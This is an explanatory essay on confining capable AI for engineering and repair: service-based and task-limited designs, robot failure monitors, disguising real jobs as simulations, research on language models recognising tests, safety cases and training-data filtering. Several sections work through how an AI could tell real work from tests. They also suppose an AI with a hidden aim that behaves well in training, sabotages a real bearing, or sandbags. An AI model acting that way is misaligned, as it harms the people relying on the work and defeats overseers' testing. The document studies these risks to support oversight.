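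He guesses that Drexler would answer by building the coordinator out of limited services too. In that case, their real disagreement is about how well such a divided system would perform. Engineering gives Drexler some support, since firms already divide the work of designing a bridge among specialists in structures, soil and drainage. But those specialists talk to one another constantly, and a system whose services did the same would lose some of the separation that makes it easy to supervise.

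Drexler revisited his proposal four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but large language models had shown that one general system could fill many narrow roles with some extra training or instructions. This partly answers Ngo, because a drainage service built on a general model can understand why somebody moved a pier. Drexler also conceded that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably build them, although he still saw no good argument for preferring them.

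*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the original report for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. A foundation model that provides a drainage service might also be able to design a reactor, which a service trained only on drainage can't do. The model's instructions and tool access keep it on drainage, so people have to be more confident that those restrictions will hold.

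### Limited goals and an AI that only answers questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed limiting the AI's goals. *Task-directed AGI*, his entry on the wiki Arbital from the 2010s, describes an AI that carries out a series of orders from people, each limited in scope and achievable with limited effort. He thinks this would be easier to get right than an AI that acts independently on its own understanding of what is good for humanity.

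A simple order can produce unlimited effort. Suppose a robot gets one point if a water tank is full and none if it isn't, a variation on Yudkowsky's example of a robot filling a cauldron. The robot fills the tank and is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. A second sensor would make it 99.99% sure, and locking people out of the building might make it surer still. Each step slightly raises its expected score, so it always has a reason to do more.

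Deducting points for effort would help. The second sensor raises the robot's expected score by only 0.0009 points, so the robot won't fit it if doing so loses it 0.01 points. Drexler similarly argues that optimisation reduces side effects when the score counts the resources a system uses and its effects outside the task. Yudkowsky's approach also includes checking with the user and letting people shut the AI down safely.

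Penalizing an AI for side effects is harder when the purpose of a project is to change its surroundings. A new bridge will move traffic, raise some house prices and alter the flow of a river. People have to tell the AI which of these effects they accept. Otherwise, the option with the least impact is not to build the bridge. Yudkowsky's proposal allows open-ended design, but it relies on people being able to describe the acceptable effects.

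The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no lasting goals and no built-in situational awareness.

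An engineer could ask a Scientist AI how likely a bridge deck is to fail within 50 years. It could also act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. People could therefore use it to help check an open-ended design that came from elsewhere.

Even if the Scientist AI only answers questions, it could be used for open-ended design. A short program could generate a million bridge designs, ask the Scientist AI how likely each one is to fail, and keep the design with the lowest predicted chance of failure. Like any large search, this would also tend to pick designs whose danger the Scientist AI had underestimated.

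The 2025 paper presented a research plan, and in June of that year Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the idea. A working system would have to match the knowledge of AI agents closely enough to judge their designs, without acquiring unintended goals from its training.

### Which proposals allow open-ended design?

| Proposal | Main limit | Open-ended design | Does it need the AI to lack situational awareness? |
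|---|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | Time, memory and departure from human behaviour | Forbidden by the commenter's rule | Yes, the AI shouldn't know whether a task is real |
| Markov blanket | The part of the world that the goal covers | Allowed inside the boundary | No |
| Drexler's services | Task, resources and time | Allowed, with people choosing among proposals | No |
| Task-directed AI | Scope of the goal, effort and side effects | Allowed if the order permits it | No |
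| Scientist AI | Goals and the ability to act | Can assess designs, and could support a search for them | Partly, since the design leaves out built-in situational awareness |

The commenter's scheme bans open-ended design through a separate rule about what to ask the AI for. Without that rule, an AI could still produce a complete bridge design in one short session, especially if it works quickly. An owner could therefore drop the ban and keep the short sessions, the memory limits and the separate ordering system. Someone who liked Drexler's services could also add the same ban to them and use them only for parts and repairs.

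The commenter's scheme would also be weakened the most if the AI could recognise real work. Short sessions would still make it harder to carry out a long plan, but an AI with a hidden aim could behave well in training and put a flaw into the one bearing it knew was real. Disguising real camera images as simulated ones is supposed to prevent this. Drexler's services don't depend on such a disguise, so they are easier to combine with a full description of the site, but people would then have to rely more on checking the design.

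## How much must a repair or fabrication system know about its surroundings?

Even a tightly confined AI needs enough information to do its job. Hobson thinks even routine work requires a lot of context about the task, while the LessWrong commenter thinks a robot can manage with much less if it stops to ask when necessary. Construction records and recent robot tests give some support to both views.

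### Jobs that look routine

The snow, electronics and bats that Hobson mentions would each change how people design or build the supposedly ordinary substation. It would need a steep roof for the snow and perhaps a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic pulses) in the walls for the electronics. Because of the bats, the builders should avoid tools that emit a lot of ultrasound. They might also have to leave room for cooling pipes, and keep large lorries away from one side because a fuel plant is in the way. If the previous cement supplier has gone out of business, somebody will have to find another and check the quality of its cement.

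People could put most of this in a written brief before work began. Weather records cover the snow, the cooling engineers know where their pipes go, and a wildlife survey would probably find the bats. But the electronics would get into the brief only if somebody thought to ask the neighbours, and the cement company might fail halfway through the job. A good brief would remove much of the difficulty, as long as someone kept it up to date.

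Repairers have to gather some of the context as they work. If someone spills coffee into a laptop, the parts that need replacing depend on where the coffee ran, so the repairer has to test parts and look for damage. When a part snaps off inside a cutting machine, someone has to find the pieces and see what they have bent. Hobson says engineers spend more time on problems like this, or on tightening and recalibrating a loose tool head, than on unloading finished parts, but he gives no figures.

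Even to remove a stuck bolt safely, a robot may need to know what is next to the bolt and what will happen there afterwards. In another of Hobson's examples, a robot levers the bolt with a crowbar that pushes against a vacuum chamber, which bends slightly and starts to leak. Or it dissolves the bolt with a chemical, and the residue reacts with something in a later step and gives off toxic gas.

Hobson's copied fusion reactor has a different problem. The AI had watched the first builders take every step but didn't know their reasons, so it copied their needlessly thick cables. Hobson thought it would also make the components that had turned out to be unnecessary and put them in a cupboard, as the builders had. A note saying that the right grade of cable was out of stock would solve part of this, but only if someone had written one.

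### Hobson's dilemma

Hobson's earlier point was that an ordinary robot can already do a job that needs no context. The next step in the argument is that any task that needs a very capable AI also needs context. If both claims are right, no task is both worth giving to a very capable AI and possible without context.

A robot on a fixed path can unload identical parts from a cutting machine, but a robot that unloads parts of many shapes, lying at odd angles, has to use vision and touch to guide its movements. That takes more than a fixed program but far less than a superintelligence, and it is still difficult. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that robot control models with excellent scores on standard tests fail sharply when someone moves the camera or changes the robot's starting position.

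Hobson took the low pay for unloading a cutting machine as a sign that the job is easy, but wages depend partly on how many people can do a job. According to an article in Capital & Main, an American news outlet, cleaning a hotel room is straightforward for people and extremely hard for computers, and it pays badly because the skills aren't scarce. The economist David Autor wrote in 2014 that there were still immense obstacles to replacing people in work that needs adaptability and common sense. Robots have improved since then, but we still can't infer much from a low wage about how much intelligence a machine would need.

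There are exceptions to the second step too. When OpenAI's model rewrote circuits for AMD, the work was difficult but needed very little context, because each new circuit only had to behave like the old one. Physical work can also need little context if people change the workplace to suit the machine, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014), in a summary of Autor's work, calls environmental control. In a factory, people can fix the lighting, clamp every part in a known position and buy steel of a certified grade. A robot winding a magnet for a fusion reactor there might need great precision, but it would need to know very little about the reactor or its neighbours.

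Systems that know a moderate amount about their surroundings can be useful, but more often in fabrication than in repair, because nobody can standardise a corroded joint under a bridge. Hobson accepted that the commenter's methods could extend fairly simple automation to the whole economy and bring moderate growth, but he saw no task in the scheme that needed superhuman intelligence. He seems to be right about most of the commenter's examples. If so, owners could give this work to AI that is only as capable as the job requires, which would be easier than confining a superintelligence.

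### How often the drawings are wrong

Builders with a finished set of drawings still send the designer many questions as formal requests for information. Suprenant (2020), in a newsletter for concrete contractors, cites a Navigant Construction Forum study of 1,362 projects that found an average of about 800 requests per project. Projects costing between $5 million and $50 million averaged 17.2 requests per million dollars, so a $10 million bridge might produce about 170. *Request for information frequency and their turnaround time in construction projects* (2019) counted 53,042 requests on 168 projects in Australia and New Zealand, or about 316 each, and found that large and complex projects tend to have more.

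A request might be about an unclear drawing rather than a surprise on the site, so these figures don't show how often the ground or the old structure differs from what the designer expected. But an unclear drawing would also stop a robot that had only the drawing to work from.

Finished structures also differ from their drawings. Designers often use a building information model (BIM), a digital model of the intended building. *When to Trust the BIM* (2026) describes research that compares these models with scans of the real building, including methods for finding misplaced pipes, ducts and cables. A mismatch can also come from an error in the scan or the model. If a repair robot finds a duct 20 centimetres from its position in the model, it has to work out the cause before it drills. Good counts of these mismatches are hard to find.

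There is more evidence on the cost of rework, or redoing part of a job, but the estimates vary widely. The Construction Industry Institute's *Costs of Quality Deviations in Design and Construction* (1987) found that rework, repair and replacement averaged 12.4% of the cost of nine industrial projects. ASCE's *How much does field rework in construction actually cost* (2026) describes construction researcher Peter Love's study of one contractor's records, in which rework averaged 0.38% of the contract value, or about 0.76% including corrections after completion.

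Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. The higher figure includes redesign, and the Construction Industry Institute's *Costs of Quality Deviations in Design and Construction* (1989) attributes roughly 80% of the added cost to design changes, errors and omissions. Excluding these reduces the higher figure from 12.4% to about 2.5%. That is still more than six times Love's lower figure, so the kind of project or the quality of the records probably also matters. Love's study found that the contractor had greatly underreported its rework. In *Capturing rework costs in projects*, two Australian projects had rework costs of 3.15% and 2.4%, mainly because clients or users changed their requirements and the contract documents had errors or gaps.

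This supports Hobson's view that a specification is only roughly right when work begins. A robot that followed every drawing perfectly would avoid some rework, but it would still build the wrong thing where the design was wrong or people changed it. Rebuilding a familiar design should cause fewer such problems than building a new industrial plant, although none of these studies separates the two.

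A few mistakes also cause much of the cost. *The Costs of Rework* (Love, Smith and colleagues, 2018) analysed 19,605 cases of rework on 346 projects by an Australian contractor. 88 of those cases accounted for 34% of the total cost, and on average each cost about 114 times as much as one of the others. A robot that dealt correctly with 99% of surprises could therefore still leave a third of the rework cost in place, if the cases it got wrong included the most expensive ones.

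### Repair by swapping parts

The commenter answered Hobson's laptop example by describing repair as a procedure simple enough for ordinary software. Each module of a machine tests itself, and a chart shows how the modules affect one another. The repairer runs the tests in the manual, takes the machine partly apart by reversing its assembly plan, and replaces the suspect module. If the fault remains, the repairer turns to the module that reported the problem, or another one connected to it.

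A robot that repairs computers needs to know a lot about them, but the manufacturer can write most of it down in advance. For example, if a computer's screen flickers, the robot replaces the cable and then tries another monitor. If the screen still flickers, the robot tries another graphics card and runs a memory test. If none of this finds the fault, the fault must be in the motherboard or the processor.

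The procedure works best when only one part is broken. Suppose the coffee has ruined both the memory and the graphics card, and the computer needs both to start. If the robot replaces one part at a time and puts the old part back whenever the computer still doesn't start, it could go through every part without finding the fault. If it leaves each new part in, it will eventually succeed, but it may replace some good parts too. If the inside is still wet, the new parts may also fail.

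A bridge's bearings, expansion joints and lengths of railing are modules in this sense, but its main girders are not, because a crew can't take one out to see whether the deck stops sagging. A crew repairing a concrete pier may have to tap the surface to find loose concrete, then cut until it reaches sound material. Because the crew decides the size of the repair as it works, it has to know how much concrete it can remove before the deck needs propping up.

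### Stopping when something looks wrong

The commenter also answered that a robot doesn't have to understand every surprise if it has the alarm that calls a supervisor when its predictions go wrong. A robot that knows nothing about liquid damage would expect the laptop to start, see a blank screen instead, and call a person. The commenter pointed out that most people can't repair a laptop either, so they take it to a specialist.

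How well this works depends on the number of jobs N, the share q that are abnormal, the share d of abnormal jobs that the detector catches, and the share f of normal jobs that set off a false alarm:

calls to a person = N × (q × d + (1 − q) × f)

missed abnormal jobs = N × q × (1 − d)

Suppose a robot does 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are abnormal. Its detector catches 95% of the abnormal jobs and raises a false alarm on 2% of the normal ones. On average, it flags 9.5 abnormal jobs and 19.8 normal ones, or about 29 in total, and misses one abnormal job in every 2,000 jobs. A person would check only about 3% of the jobs, which would save a great deal of labour.

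But more than one in 100 repairs to old structures may be abnormal. If 100 of the 1,000 jobs were abnormal, the same detector would call a person 113 times and miss five abnormal jobs.

Real detectors also do worse than this. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-based monitor at Siemens on a robot that picks up reels, passes them from one arm to the other and packs them. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures with no false triggers, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. With 40 trials, though, the true rate of false triggers could still be as high as 7%. The monitor had also learned from labelled examples of this task, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar jobs. Ahmed and Nag's monitor, which looks for signs of trouble inside the robot's control model, caught 8 of 11 failures on a physical robot and raised one false alarm in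 eight successful runs.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports larger tests, but only in simulation. One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for a while. The table applies each measured rate to 1,000 jobs, 10 of them abnormal, on the assumption that every abnormal job would lead to a failure.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms on good runs | Calls in 1,000 jobs | Abnormal jobs missed |
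|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 2% | 29 | 0.5 |
| Ajith and colleagues, physical robot | 83% | None seen | 8 | 1.7 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, physical robot | 73% | 12.5% | 131 | 2.7 |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, first control model | 88% | 7.3% | 81 | 1.2 |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, second control model | 52% | 7.0% | 75 | 4.8 |

The numbers for physical robots are rough because the tests were small. A detector's rates can also change outside the conditions it was set up for. *RESCUE* reports that another monitor, set to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs, gave them on 26.5% of new ones. At that rate, a person would get about 265 false alarms in 1,000 successful jobs.

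An alarm may also come too late. For one control model, the researchers restarted each of 66 failed runs from many earlier points. Only 14 of the runs had any point from which carrying on gave the robot at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also back away and try again. A robot under a bridge might already have sheared the bolt by the time the alarm sounds.

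These researchers found that stopping the robot and starting again often wasn't worthwhile. In their main tests, even a detector that caught every failure would lose more time than it saved if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. But their calculation counts only the time a failure wastes. In the 1,000-job example, the calls are worth making if each abnormal job would otherwise cause a greater loss than making about three calls, and if the person called can prevent the damage. A dropped reel might not cause that much loss, but a drill hitting a gas main easily would.

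Some mistakes don't look abnormal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the example of a robot that picks up the wrong cup without triggering any system-health alarm. A bridge robot could likewise fit a bolt of the wrong grade smoothly. Hobson also pointed out that a simulator trained only on camera images wouldn't predict the reading on a Geiger counter. A monitor that compares the simulator's predictions with camera images would therefore miss a radiation leak, however accurate those predictions were.

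### Asking a person

Hobson agreed that an AI needs some way to identify which facts it lacks and get someone to find them. His example was an AI designing a bridge without a survey of the ground. If it could only generate plausible designs, it might guess wrong about the rock under the site, and the builders would discover the mistake halfway through the job.

Asking takes little time when the person can see the answer immediately. If a remote supervisor needs ten minutes for each of the 29 calls in the worked example, the total is about five hours per 1,000 jobs. Questions about a design take much longer: the average request for information takes about eight hours of work and costs $1,080, according to the Navigant study that Suprenant cites. At that price, the 29 calls would cost about $32,000, or $32 a job. That is reasonable for replacing a bridge bearing but far too much for moving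 a part from a cutting machine to a table.

The answer may also arrive too late to help. Construction Junkie's *The Cost of RFIs and Best Practices for Construction Professionals*, which reports Navigant's findings, puts the average response time at just under ten days and says about 22% of requests never get an answer. On the $10 million bridge, that would leave nearly 40 questions unanswered. Human crews face the same delays, but they can often work on something else or find a sensible way round the problem. A robot in a short session with no memory would find both much harder, so it would need someone on call who could make decisions.

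A useful question also has to describe the problem. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, a person watching can't tell whether the robot misjudged the position or decided to close too early. The monitor that Ahmed and colleagues built is designed to report which of these happened inside the control model. This could save the supervisor some investigation, but only if the report is right.

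### Which facts each role needs

How much context a robot needs depends as much on where it works as on how much it decides for itself. A factory robot can make a complicated part knowing very little about the outside world, but a repair robot may need a long record of a joint's history to free it, even if the joint is simple.

| Role | Task context it needs | Would these facts show that the job is real? |
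|---|---|---|
| Repeat a motion | Size and position of the posts, and whether a person is within reach | No |
| Make a part to a drawing | The drawing, the grade of steel, wear on the tool, condition of the machine | No |
| Diagnose and repair | Past inspections, what the joint supports, what is behind it, the result of each test | Possibly, especially the test results |
| Adapt a known design to a site | Ground, floods, traffic, buried pipes, access, local suppliers | They would identify a place, but not whether anyone will build there |
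| Redesign within a specification | Loads, connections to the old structure, available materials, reasons for the original details | Usually not |
| Choose and design something new | All the site facts, plus the budget and what the people affected want | They might suggest a real project, but a student exercise could include them too |

A practice task can include any fact that people knew before the job started. It could use the real snow records, drawings and bat survey, so none of these would prove that the job was real. It is harder to include facts that the AI learns by acting, such as how a seized bolt moves when a robot turns it, an engineer's reply to an unexpected question, or a price from a cement company that nobody had contacted before. To include these, people would have to simulate a response to whatever the AI decided to do.

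Repair depends more than most design does on facts learned on the spot. A designer can work from records, but someone mending a jammed joint has to keep trying things and watching what happens. The commenter would allow repairs and forbid new bridges, so the permitted work includes some of the tasks for which realistic practice is hardest to create.

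## Can an AI be kept from knowing whether its task is real?

The LessWrong commenter's plan depends on real and simulated work looking the same to the AI, but what a robot learns by acting is hard to fake. The commenter would address this partly by altering real camera images to resemble the simulator's. This might hide the difference during a few seconds of simple work in a workshop, but it would be much harder to fool a capable system that designs a bridge or spends an afternoon repairing one.

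### Redrawing what the robot sees

Under the commenter's scheme, a program describes each real image, and an image generator draws a new picture from the description, with the flaws that simulated pictures have. If a camera photographs a rusty bolt under a bridge, the description might record the bolt's size and angle, how far the rust has spread, and where the nearest tool is. The generator then draws a bolt that matches this description, and the robot never sees the grain, lighting or reflections of the original image.

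Hobson thought this trick was useful but far from certain to work. In his example, a simulation shows scorching sunshine one day and snow the next. Each picture could look perfect, but the sequence would still be wrong. If the weather made sense from one day to the next, the AI could infer that the work was probably real. Redrawing the pictures doesn't fix this, because the sunshine and the snow are both in the description.

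People could add seasons to the simulator, but the AI might then notice that simulated rust never spreads faster on the side facing the sea, or that simulated deliveries are never late after a public holiday. Hobson pointed out that a simulator with all the patterns the AI knows would itself be worryingly intelligent.

This objection is stronger for some jobs than for others. The simulator has to match only the patterns that show up in the task, so it doesn't need to model weather for a robot that spends ten seconds lifting a part out of a cutting machine. A simulator that only predicts the next image might also contain a great deal of knowledge without pursuing any aims, which is the hope behind Bengio's Scientist AI.

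People could also leave the weather out of the description, or replace it with the simulator's weather. That works only when the weather doesn't affect the task. A robot on a frozen girder needs to know about the ice, and a false description could make it slip.

### How quickly small differences add up

Information theory sets a limit on what redrawing can do. Let Y be whether the job is real, X the original image, D the description and R the redrawn picture. If the generator sees only the description, then

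I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I(Y; R) is the amount of information, in bits, that the redrawn picture gives about whether the job is real. Redrawing can destroy evidence but can't add any. This holds only if real and simulated images both go through the same two programs. If engineers redrew the real images and showed the simulator's output directly, any quirk of the generator would reveal which jobs are real.

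A picture generated from a description can still contain evidence of whether the task is real. If 12% of real bolts are wet but only 10% of simulated ones are, a generator that draws wet bolts faithfully will reproduce that difference. One such clue is very weak evidence, but a robot sees thousands of frames, so the clues can add up.

Suppose some feature of the picture follows a normal distribution, and its average is δ standard deviations higher in real frames than in simulated ones. If the frames are independent, and real and simulated jobs are equally common, the best possible accuracy after n frames is

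accuracy = Φ(δ × √n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The table uses a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, which would be invisible to a person.

| Time at 30 frames a second | Independent frames | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single frame | 1 | 50.4% |
| 13 seconds | 400 | 58% |
| 1 minute | 1,800 | 66% |
| Just under 6 minutes | 10,000 | 84% |
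| 15 minutes | 27,000 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 108,000 | 99.9% |

Short sessions therefore help a good deal. After 13 seconds, the AI's guess about whether its task is real is little better than a coin toss. Cutting a session to a quarter of its length helps as much as halving the shift, and it may take far fewer resources than improving the simulator.

But the AI also has to forget what it saw. Suppose 25 sessions of 400 frames each are either all real or all simulated, and each session passes on a single yes-or-no guess about which. A later session that follows the majority of those guesses would be right about 79% of the time. Even the sparse notes in the commenter's scheme could hold one such guess.

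Assuming that the frames are independent overstates how accurate the AI would be. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the second adds little information to the first. If a feature's random variation has a correlation of 0.99 from one frame to the next, and the correlation fades steadily over time, 10,000 frames provide only as much information as about 50 independent ones. The AI's accuracy then falls from 84% to 53%, and it would need about 18 hours of video to get back to 84%.

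However, the calculation also leaves out evidence that would help the AI. It counts only one feature of each picture. With 100 independent features, each shifted by 0.02, the same 50 frames would allow 76% accuracy. It also omits clues that exist only in the order of events. A sunny frame and a snowy frame can each be ordinary, so no average over single frames would reveal Hobson's mistake about the seasons.

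The AI also has to know which way each feature shifts, which is difficult if it has never seen a job that it knew was real. Real jobs may also be rare. If the AI does 1,000 practice jobs for every real one, a clue that is right 84% of the time raises the chance that a job is real from 0.1% to only about 0.5%. But an hour of independent frames raises it to about two in three. Giving the AI many practice jobs is therefore useful alongside short sessions, but can't replace them.

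### What survives redrawing

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried something very close to the commenter's trick on web images. They trained a neural network to identify which of three large collections a picture came from. It was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then had one AI model write a one-sentence caption for each picture and another draw a new picture from the caption. A network trained on the new pictures still identified the right collection 58.1% of the time.

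Longer descriptions revealed more. A model trained on the captions themselves reached 63.8% with single sentences and 66.1% with paragraphs. This is a problem for repair work, because a robot can't repair a joint from a sentence such as "a gloved hand turns a rusty bolt", even though that sentence would hide a lot. A description that records every crack and stain would be much more useful, but it would also contain more evidence of whether the task is real.

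These results probably overstate the problem for a workshop robot. The collections differ greatly in content, since one has many outdoor scenes with people and another has a lot of digital graphics. A simulator built to copy one workshop should resemble it much more closely than these collections resemble each other. The networks also learned from a million labelled pictures per collection, and nobody would give a confined AI a labelled set of real and simulated jobs.

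In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) think the collections differ less in content than such tests suggest. They found that networks can identify a collection from traces of its original image sizes, which remain after researchers resize every picture to the same dimensions. When they had a program group the pictures by content, without telling it which collection each came from, the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance.

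This is mostly good news for redrawing, because a caption should remove most traces of image size. But grouping by content is a weak test of what an AI could find, because the program sorts images into the most obvious groups, such as dogs and beaches, and isn't designed to detect the small differences that separate the collections. Zeng and colleagues' network was trained to detect those differences, and it did much better than guessing.

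Engineers can't judge by eye whether simulated jobs look real enough, either. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite an earlier study of the same three collections in which 20 human experts averaged 45.4% accuracy, while a network reached 84.7%. Anyone using the commenter's scheme would have to train a separate network to tell real jobs from simulated ones and keep improving the simulator until that network failed. A more capable AI might still be able to tell them apart.

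### How well models recognise tests

Most measurements of an AI's ability to recognize a test come from language models reading text. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) trace these measurements to the Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024. In one of its tasks, models judged whether short excerpts came from a test or from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

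Both later benchmarks use AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of Needham's nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model scored below a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a practical purpose. The researchers chose the best questions for each model, because those that worked for one model could work poorly for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested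 scored highest.

If the ratings followed normal distributions, a score of 0.89 would correspond to about 81% accuracy, the level the camera example reaches after roughly four minutes of independent frames. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models notice without prompting, because they asked the models directly. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

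The answers also depended on the question. GPT-5.4 almost always said that a set of realistic office tasks had a practical purpose, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually identified them as tests. A model can apparently find a task realistic and still think it belongs to a benchmark, so realism alone may not convince it that the task is real.

Developers also report what models say unprompted. Li and colleagues cite the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model, in which the rate of stated test awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite the company's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview on the possibility that a model recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites another 2026 Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined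 to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can examine. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one addressed to a model talking to a real user and the other to a model talking to an AI evaluator, and measured the average difference in the model's internal activity. At each model's best layer, this difference separated ordinary chats from an honesty test with a score above 0.7.

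Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness. Prompts with the most test-like internal scores were hardly more likely than others to make a model mention a test. The scores also have weaknesses. The same method did worse than chance at some layers, and ordinary chats differ from an honesty test in style as well as purpose, so the scores may partly reflect style. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that such internal signals persist when researchers rewrite the prompts to control for format.

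Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. In a 2025 experiment described in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), compliance rates differed by more than one percentage point between conditions for only five of 25 models. The commenter's scheme is meant to keep the AI from recognising a test at all, so unchanged behaviour wouldn't be enough to show that it works.

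The term "situational awareness" can cause confusion here. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports that the best language models beat the average of 36 people on overall awareness. But it takes its idea of situational awareness from the engineer Mica Endsley, who used the term for noticing what is happening around you, understanding it and predicting what comes next. That is much closer to task context, and people would want it in a repair robot.

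### Can anyone show that a model is unaware?

Google DeepMind has tried to make this argument formally in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both great stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of them.

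*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument using methods from other safety-critical industries. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They judged the awareness tests narrow. The results moderately supported the claim that the model didn't reliably show the particular behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked basic situational awareness in real use.

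One reason the reviewers gave was that nobody had proved the model wasn't sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Another was that the safety case didn't make clear whether it covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory, which could give it more clues. Finally, situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer was working to increase it even though the safety case depended on the model lacking it. A bridge owner who wanted proof that a repair model lacked this awareness would face the same difficulties.

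A writer on LessWrong had earlier proposed a more direct check for a hypothetical AI that works in separate steps. Its weights never change, and its only memory between steps is a file that people can read and edit. Engineers would record the inputs from a real job and rerun them in a simulator, alongside similar generated inputs. If the model's output changed for no reason related to the task, they would treat this as a bug and fix it.

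The proponent's example is a rocket landing. Adding "you are in the real world" to the model's instructions, or telling it that the passengers want to shut down AI research, should not change the signals it sends to the engines.

Comparing a model's behaviour in simulated and real jobs has an advantage over questioning it, because the comparison depends on what the model does. The comparison is most useful when the inputs differ only in signs of being real. Replaying an exact recording would prove nothing, since a system with no memory or randomness gives the same output whatever it has inferred about whether the job is real. But if a robot tightened a bolt to 200 newton metres in every simulated version of a job and to 170 in the real one, engineers would have good reason to investigate, even if the robot's model had never mentioned a test.

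If 299 randomly chosen pairs showed no difference, engineers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar pairs would show one. They would still learn nothing about clues that none of the pairs contained. The check also works best when a task has one right answer. In open-ended design, a small change in the site description could justify a different bridge, and it would be hard to tell whether the AI changed its design for that reason or because it recognized whether the task was real.

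The other participant in that discussion expected sufficiently intelligent models to become aware regardless of what people wanted. This participant also thought that awareness would be hard to measure if the AI was trying to deceive its testers, and that somebody could build a more aware agent around an unaware model. The proponent replied that the surrounding software could contain information showing that the job was real, as long as the model's actions didn't change. That seems right for a rocket's engine controls, but it seems much harder to confirm for an agent that writes its own plans.

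### Filtering and unlearning

If disguise isn't enough, developers could try to make the AI worse at recognising real work. The most thorough way would be to leave the relevant material out of its training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes how developers can filter knowledge about biological weapons out of an AI's training data. A program searches each document for words on a blocklist, and a small AI model then examines any document that contains more than two of them. Over 90% of documents didn't need this second check, which used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. According to *DETER* (2026), such filtering lasts substantially better than methods that remove knowledge after training.

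The nearest equivalent for situational awareness is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how writing about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it. The researchers filtered out general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, using a blocklist that caught 9.3% of the data from the main stage of training. Measurements of how such filtering affects evaluation awareness are hard to find.

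Filtering the training data may have only a limited effect. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced a stock disclaimer that begins "As an AI language model, I don't have". After training on four trillion tokens of text that included the phrase, one family of models hardly ever completed it in the usual way. Fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens of example answers then made the usual completion about 200 times as likely. Developers who filtered only the main training data could therefore restore the model's picture of itself during fine-tuning.

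Heidari and colleagues found that the internal difference between tests and ordinary chats existed before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning strengthened it. A model can recognise that a school maths problem looks like an exam without having been trained on text about AI. Filtering might therefore remove some of a model's information about itself while leaving much of its ability to recognise a test.

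Filtering also removes useful knowledge, as *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out for subjects with both harmful and harmless uses. This applies strongly to engineering, where simulation, load tests and inspections are part of the job. A model that had never read about simulators would be poor at structural engineering, and one that had never read about AI would struggle to design a data centre.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on a chosen subject towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on other subjects the same. *ConceptGuard* warns that current methods may only hide the knowledge. *DETER* compared RMU with filtering and with a third approach, which combines filtering with active suppression of the subject during training, by trying to teach the subject back to each model. The combined approach more than doubled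 resistance to relearning compared with either of the other methods, and did limited damage to the model's other abilities.

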